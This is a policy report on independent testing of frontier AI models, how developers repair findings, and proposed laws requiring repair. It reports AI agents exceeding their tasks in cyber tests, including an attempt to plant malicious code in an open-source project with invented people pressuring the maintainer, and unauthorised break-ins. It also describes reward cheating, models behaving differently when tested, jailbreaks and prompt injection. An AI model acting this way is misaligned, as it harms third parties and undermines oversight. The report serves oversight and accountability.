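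The institute kept some of its access to models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 1 December it published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested with safeguards off, as ordinary customers can't. Another of its December reports, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic was sharing unreleased models again by November.

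| Model | What UK AISI received |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Access before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly nothing until after American testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | A pre-release version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | A version with safeguards off |

It is unclear whether American testers went first with the last two models. If they did, and that becomes the rule, the British tests will come later in the developer's schedule. If the Americans use their full 30 days and the British then need two weeks, the developer has to either hold the model for about six weeks or let the British finish after launch, when users are already exposed to any flaws they find.

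The American reason has some merit. A model that is very good at finding flaws endangers any network whose flaws haven't been fixed, and officials may want a head start. But UK AISI has been one of the more productive testers at finding weaknesses in American models, including the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards. Infrastructure owners refused DHS's visits for their own reasons, such as fear of liability. In this case, the US government asked the model's owner to turn away another government's testers, who had no enforceable right to test because the agreement was voluntary.

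### When the test itself did harm

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, describes the incident in detail.

The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. The institute ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in all, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. It counted 19 actions, across ten runs, that went beyond the agent's task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

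That makes nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3 per cent). The difference between the models is probably real, but the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of a single sustained effort. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, though it acknowledged that several cases had come close.

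The institute attributed the problem to several causes, including its own failures. It had routinely given agents open internet access and had not revisited that choice quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, so the institute learned of the problem only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to treat success within the rules as impossible. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

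Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to do three things before restarting them: control internet access more tightly, monitor each test as it runs, and rethink how it designs tests. By 1 October it had made the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

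A repair came nine weeks after discovery, and the work is not finished. This is the institute's own account, but it said in August that it also intended to have METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident. Unlike a water utility, the institute could stop while it made the changes.

The pause was still in force when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their new models on 22 September, so even with full access the institute could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on them before release.

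Anthropic paused external cyber testing after incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, which it attributed to errors in an outside company's test environment. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that it resumed testing on 31 August with new conditions. Testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep them on isolated systems with no internet access by default, check the systems' security beforehand and monitor the model throughout.

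These rules are sensible, and UK AISI reached similar ones independently. But they make tests less realistic, since a real attacker has internet access, so a tester may underestimate what a model can do. They also let a developer decide whether an outside tester is fit to examine its product. Anthropic has good reason to do that at the moment, but another developer could use the same power to limit what testers find.

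### Scoring the promises

Researchers can't check compliance with agreements they haven't read, but AI companies have also made public promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses. The commitments set no deadline for fixing the weaknesses that testers or outsiders found.

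Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments and applied it to what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Because the scores depend on public disclosure, a company that kept a promise quietly would look the same as one that broke it. This probably matters most for the security of model weights, since a careful company may prefer not to describe its defences. Scores can also be too high, because a company can earn credit for publishing a long account of its outside testing without having fixed much.

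In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can be fatal. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

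These marks are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Companies generally failed to specify there the capability level at which they would pause development. Without that threshold, when an outside tester reports an alarming result, the company can still decide whether it is serious enough to justify a pause.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had independent experts assess eight companies on 35 indicators for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI each got an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or slightly worse. The index covers much more than testing, so these grades are only a rough guide to how a company treats outside findings.

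All of these scores predate the May 2026 agreements and the June order, so they measure how companies handled earlier, looser promises. They also don't show what share of the problems found were fixed. A future edition could come closer to measuring that by checking, for each outside test a company mentions publicly, whether the company described what it changed as a result and whether the tester confirmed the change.

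## What was fixed after outside tests of AI models

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what they had changed after CAISI and UK AISI attacked their systems. The two posts are among the most detailed public records of AI repairs, partly because the testers published so little. CAISI's own account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), came 13 days later. It mentioned "concrete security improvements" but described none of them. Both CAISI and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' posts. The public evidence on whether the developers fixed what the testers found therefore comes mainly from the developers.

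What counts as a fix depends on the finding. Some findings are ordinary software bugs, which engineers can patch. Others are weak safeguards, which developers can strengthen, though testers usually break them again with more effort. A few concern the model's own tendencies, such as cheating on tasks. Developers can try to train these away, but it is hard to tell whether the training worked.

### Software bugs

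In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining two software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried four times would have about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

OpenAI repaired the flaws in one business day, but users were exposed for longer because the product was already on the market. OpenAI doesn't say how long the flaws had existed or whether CAISI retried the attack after the repair. A retest would have been easy, since CAISI already had a working attack.

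OpenAI also doesn't say which parts of the attack it fixed. Patching the software flaws would have been enough to stop this attack and could plausibly be done in a day. The hijacking is much harder to prevent. It is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document trick the agent into working for someone else. OpenAI has said that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*. An attacker who finds another software flaw in an agent may therefore be able to combine it with a new way of hijacking the agent.

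UK AISI found a different kind of bug when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that summer. Under some product settings, harmful material could pass into or out of the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the settings. Such a bug can matter more than the filter's quality, because a filter can't block material it never checks.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the 186-page document on the security blog ai.rud.is, says the company had not noticed the gap earlier and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Closing the gap was probably quick once Anthropic knew about it.

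### Weak safeguards

Most of the weaknesses that the government testers found in 2025 were in safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of what they found. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses, in which planted text got past the classifiers, and improved its detection of two others that involved disguised requests. The fourth was a universal jailbreak, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The fifth came from an automated system that the testers built to refine attacks, and Anthropic was still working on its response when it published the post.

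Rebuilding the safeguards was probably the most valuable of these repairs because it targeted a whole class of attacks, while a patch may stop only the version a tester found. But Anthropic gives no dates for the repairs and no total number of findings, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it fixed problems or how many it left unfixed.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological misuse is the best public example of repeated retesting. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI says it sorted by urgency. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say whether every report led to a change.

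By the end of the testing, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding an attack that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Unlike the testers, a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

OpenAI also tested its improved monitors against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had already found. This helps check that old weaknesses have not returned, but a monitor trained on known attacks may do much better against them than against new ones. UK AISI's repeated attempts to find new attacks are therefore better evidence of improvement.

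Some criticism of a safeguard can't be addressed with a patch. VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, found only three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI's main criticism was that the product relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated the monitoring might face few other defenses. VentureBeat describes OpenAI as redesigning whole parts of the product after outside testing, but that doesn't show whether the product now relies less on monitoring.

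### How much harder safeguards are to break

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the second.

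Both attacks worked about equally well. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and these jailbreaks generally got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. So developers had made it much harder to break in, but had done little to limit what an attacker could get afterwards.

The expert needed 10 minutes for the first system because the weakness was already public and the developer had not fixed it. The second system took seven hours because the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The difference in time therefore reflects whether developers had fixed known weaknesses, as well as how they designed their systems. Repair speed matters because once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

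The fortyfold increase also overstates how much safeguards in general have improved. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

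More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing them. If that is right, outside findings are valuable because they help developers direct that effort, and more capable models will not solve the problem on their own.

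UK AISI later needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, close to the seven hours needed for the best biological safeguards of 2025. This suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology, although it is only one test of one model. The testers have presumably become more skilled too, so a safeguard that takes six hours to break now may be stronger than one that took six hours a year earlier.

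UK AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse, giving governments and companies time to prepare for a new capability before criminals can easily use it. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Infrastructure owners benefit from the delay only if they use it to fix known weaknesses.

### Tendencies of the model itself

A model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, as agents nearly did in UK AISI's July 2026 cyber tests. Anthropic's examples are the four break-ins by Claude models during tests.

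Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

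Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious, but the search relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

The right repair depends on why the incidents happened. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. If Claude believed the instructions, cutting off the connection may be most of the repair. If Claude would have gone ahead even after recognising that a system was real, isolating the test only hides the problem until the model is used somewhere with internet access.

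Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that position. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that it could have been handled better. It matters who classifies a finding, because a developer that classifies a tendency as a bug can close it with a much simpler repair.

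UK AISI has rebuilt its test environment since the July incident, but that did not change the models. In September, Anthropic said it planned to assess how Mythos 5 had behaved in the institute's tests.

Retraining a model can make its behaviour worse. Paul Christiano, who led safety at CAISI until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A tester who then sees less cheating can't easily tell whether the model has stopped or is hiding it better.

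Retesting is harder still when a model can recognise tests, because it might behave better during them. A patched server is straightforward to retest because scanning does not make it behave better. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has worked with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this joint work showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects how it behaves. UK AISI appears to see a growing problem, since it titled one of its December 2026 reports *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

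### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Besides testing models, METR has examined Anthropic's written case that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would limit the damage. It is least confident about the barriers, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned throughout and nobody knew.

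Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

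This verdict is much less reassuring than "low risk" sounds, because an argument that rests on what a model can't do gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the developer's safeguards stay the same. Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made only minor changes and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear, but readers can't know how many reviews a company with a veto has blocked.

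So far, the most visible response to METR's objections has been better reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered drafts of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, which Anthropic revised during the review. In March 2026 METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. The first version was dated 11 February, and METR received the second on 3 March. In May METR (2026) found that part of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research, and then reviewed a revised version.

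METR handled follow-up unusually well in the two 2026 cases. It reviewed the revised report, explained what it expected the public version to contain, and promised another review if later changes affected its opinion. But a better-argued report can make the model safer only if writing it leads the developer to run new tests or find a problem, or if readers act on it.

METR had much more access for a later review, and it disagreed with Anthropic more sharply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This matters more than a weak argument, because crossing a threshold is supposed to prompt action. The August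 report also changed the threshold for automated research, so outside reviewers have to judge the company against a threshold that the company can change.

Anthropic could also redact non-public information from this review. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. This arrangement is sensible for any confidential assessment, including a CISA visit to a power company, because the assessor can protect the owner's confidential information and still disclose that some was withheld.

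### The public cases side by side

The table lists the public cases in which an outside tester reported a weakness to a developer. "Unknown" marks details missing from the public accounts.

| Finding and tester | What the developer did | Time taken | Did the tester check the repair? | Did release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | Stopped the attack | One business day | Unknown | No, already released |
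| Weak biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (UK AISI) | Changed settings, enforcement and classifiers | Several rounds over about three months | Yes, repeatedly | Unknown |
| Three partial weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent (FAR.AI) | Redesigned parts of the product after outside testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weak classifiers on Claude models (CAISI and UK AISI) | Patched some, rebuilt the structure, still working on one | Unknown | Testers received newer versions | Unknown |
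| Universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5 (UK AISI) | Updated the safeguards several times | Unknown | Tried, but a configuration problem prevented it | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its task (UK AISI) | Planned an assessment of its behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weaknesses in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR) | Revised the report | 20 days between versions | Yes | Does not apply |

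The table omits UK AISI's December results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra because the institute tested both models with their safeguards off.

The ChatGPT Agent flaws are the only product weaknesses with a published repair time. The case probably became well known partly because the repair was so fast. It is good evidence of how quickly OpenAI can fix a serious software bug, but weak evidence of how quickly developers usually act.

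None of the developers says that an outside finding delayed a launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, while UK AISI was still testing their safeguards. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and made them generally available. In his reply to Calvin, which appears in Mowshowitz's article, Amodei presents the delay as Anthropic's own costly choice and mentions no outside finding. Even so, the delay shows that a developer can choose to hold a release until a safeguard is ready.

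Published cases also leave out most of what went wrong. Testers have a good reason not to publish a jailbreak that still works, since it would help attackers. That reason disappears once the developer has blocked the jailbreak, but nobody outside the agreements can make either side publish it. Companies may also be able to keep findings private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. Any of the companies could withdraw from the study. METR needed those terms to get four competitors to take part, but they also allowed a company to withdraw because of an embarrassing result.

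The largest gap in the evidence is the total number of weaknesses found. OpenAI gives a rough count of UK AISI's reports on one set of safeguards, and Anthropic gives only examples. CAISI counts its evaluations but has not published how many weaknesses those evaluations found. A developer that fixed 12 of 15 weaknesses could publish the same post as one that fixed 12 of 60.

Lawsuits may supply some of these numbers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His allegation concerns incidents in general, not findings by outside testers. If it is even roughly right, the public hears about only a small share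 of the incidents a developer knows about.

### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor who works inside a company can see more than one who receives a finished model. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

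OpenAI's version followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them in line |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
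| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find and correct problems |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, so a model can also learn to cheat for the reward. ITPro reports that, depending on the work, the assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

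Much of this access would help an assessor trace a finding to its fix. Apollo Research will be able to see behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged and records of how the company intervened. Comparing the two would show which problems prompted a response, information that the public accounts leave out. If the records are complete, Apollo could also work out what share of the cases it examines led to a response.

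However, none of the four has the announced task of checking whether OpenAI repairs the problems they find. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes a pilot of only six weeks, and Apollo will have six people at the company for only four months. In 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI spent about three months on rounds of attack and repair, mostly on safeguards, which a developer can change faster than a model's tendencies. Apollo might stay long enough to see a repair finished, but Transluce would probably leave before OpenAI had finished a substantial one.

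The assessors may also struggle to learn why OpenAI left something unfixed, because a repair usually leaves a trace in the code, but a decision not to make one may exist only in conversations and messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

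OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, and they can ask OpenAI for a statement about information they learned informally. Asking for a statement helps an assessor publish accurate information, but it also tells the company what the assessor has heard.

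Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up and the assessors are credible. He thinks they should also recognise that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, except that OpenAI was under some pressure. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

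OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. A fixed delay could work like Project Zero's 90-day deadline, giving OpenAI time to fix a problem and a reason to finish. A delay that OpenAI could keep extending would remove that reason. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Writing mainly for them may get problems fixed quickly, though it leaves outsiders with less to check.

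Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. So if OpenAI refused to show whether it had fixed a serious problem Apollo found, Apollo could tell the public that it had not been able to check.

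## The case for compulsory repair of AI findings, and the objections

The assessors now working inside OpenAI can publish what they find, but they cannot make the company fix it. A law could require fixes, but existing AI laws deal mostly with testing and reporting. The bills before Congress go further in different ways. The effect of a duty to repair would depend on exactly what it required.

### Six kinds of repair duty

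Suppose an outside tester examines an AI agent three weeks before launch and finds that instructions hidden in a web page can make the agent send its user's saved passwords to an attacker. The attack works in 30 of 100 attempts. The table applies six possible duties to this invented finding, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | What the developer must do | How it could comply and leave users exposed |
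|---|---|---|
| Written response | Answer the tester in writing | Reply that it is studying the problem |
| Fix or explain | Repair the weakness or give a reason for leaving it | Explain that few users save passwords |
| Deadline | Repair it within, say, 30 days | Block the tester's exact wording on day 29 |
| Retest | Let the tester attack the repaired agent | Allow too little time to find a new version of the attack |
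| Publication of open findings | Appear on a public list of unrepaired findings, without details | Put up with the publicity, as Google has over several Pixel flaws |
| Hold on release | Keep the agent off the market until it passes | Give it to selected customers first, if the rule covers only public release |

A law can combine these duties, and some of them depend on each other. A developer that faces a deadline but no retest can do the minimum, and one that faces a retest but no deadline can put off the repair indefinitely.

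A retest also needs a pass mark. Suppose the law required the attack to work less than once in 100 attempts. If the true rate were exactly one in 100 and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts in a row would still fail 37 per cent of the time. The tester would need about 300 straight failures to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The tester would also have to try new wordings, because the developer has already seen the old one.

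### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer responds to its risk assessments and uses outside assessors. The law doesn't require the developer to fix any particular finding. But a developer can be fined up to $1 million if it breaks a promise in its framework to repair certain weaknesses before release, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

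New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers later dropped that ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Requiring an audit does not oblige a developer to repair what the auditor finds, although a bad audit gives the developer a reason to act.

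The reporting rules probably miss most findings too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as a death or loss of property. A tester usually finds a weakness before anyone has been hurt.

California came closer to a repair duty in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

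The European Union goes further than any American state. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Developers must therefore act on these risks, but the Act sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to fix each finding. The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses.

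A code of practice published in 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, and then assess the model again. These commitments combine repair, retesting and a hold on release, but the developer sets the criteria for an acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

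The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, contains the clearest duty to repair. From December 2027, manufacturers must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", normally for at least five years. Lawmakers wrote the Act with ordinary software in mind. It would cover a bug in an AI company's downloadable app, but probably not a jailbreak of a model that people use through a website, because the Act largely excludes standalone online services.

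### What the bills in Congress would add

The most detailed procedure for handling findings is in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

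1. At least every six months, the assessor reports to the company and the department at the same time and recommends any corrective actions.
2. The company has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. The assessor has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessor's report, the company sends the department its own report, including the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessor's report.

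The department could order another assessment at any time to check whether the company had carried out the recommendations. An assessor who learned that the company's account was no longer accurate would have to report that within seven days.

The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that skip a step or mislead the department. It doesn't expressly penalise a company that describes its plans honestly, gets an unfavourable opinion and changes nothing. The drafters evidently expected this to happen sometimes, since an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, but not if it recommended adequate repairs and the company failed to make them.

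A model meets the bill's safety standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could also argue for leaving a weakness unfixed in a very useful model, even if the same weakness would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

Only the emergency power comes close to forcing a repair. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The order would describe any repair that could remove the danger, and the company would have to fix the weakness or leave the model switched off. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, fairly describes it as a visibility bill backed by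 a strong threat.

By early December, two stronger proposals had followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

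Under either proposal, a developer would have to repair any weakness that blocked its model's approval. An approval requirement does less to compel repair of weaknesses that are too minor to block a release or that someone finds after launch. The SAFE AI Act partly fills that gap by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability raises the developer's own loss from a failure, so it most directly addresses the economic problem that owners ignore other people's losses.

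| Law or bill | Status | What would force a developer to fix a finding |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force; from January 2027 | Promises in the developer's own framework |
| SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Pressure from an outside audit |
| EU AI Act | In force | A general duty to reduce systemic risks, and Commission demands |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Repair duty from December 2027 | A duty to repair product vulnerabilities without delay |
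| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | An emergency order, and promises in the developer's framework |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | A blocked release, government standards and liability |

Before these bills, in September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also proposed withholding approval. Their proposal would bar the sale of advanced AI systems that had not met safety criteria, with the Department of Energy running the tests (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The politics have changed since then, as Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). However, President Trump opposes new AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take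 about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### The argument for a duty

Supporters of these bills point first to companies' self-interest. "No industry gets to police itself", Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, argued that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary preparation before a powerful system goes into wide use.

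Schiff adds competition to this argument. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he said in October there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to work. In the password example, a developer that postpones its launch by three weeks to rebuild the agent may lose customers to a rival that launches with the same flaw. If both have to make the repair, it gives neither an advantage over the other. This is a better argument for a repair duty than the general complaint about self-policing, because it applies even to developers who want to make the repair.

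A third argument is that voluntary review does not give the public accountability. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, in which government and industry exchange information, from accountability, which needs standards, transparency and a way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The nonprofit wants independent industry self-regulation to supply much of that accountability, so it agrees with supporters of compulsory repair about the problem but not the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reported.

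Most of these people argue for outside oversight in general. Few argue specifically for compulsory repair, though it follows fairly naturally from their position. If a danger is serious enough for the law to require a search for it, it is hard to defend letting the company leave it in place without giving a reason.

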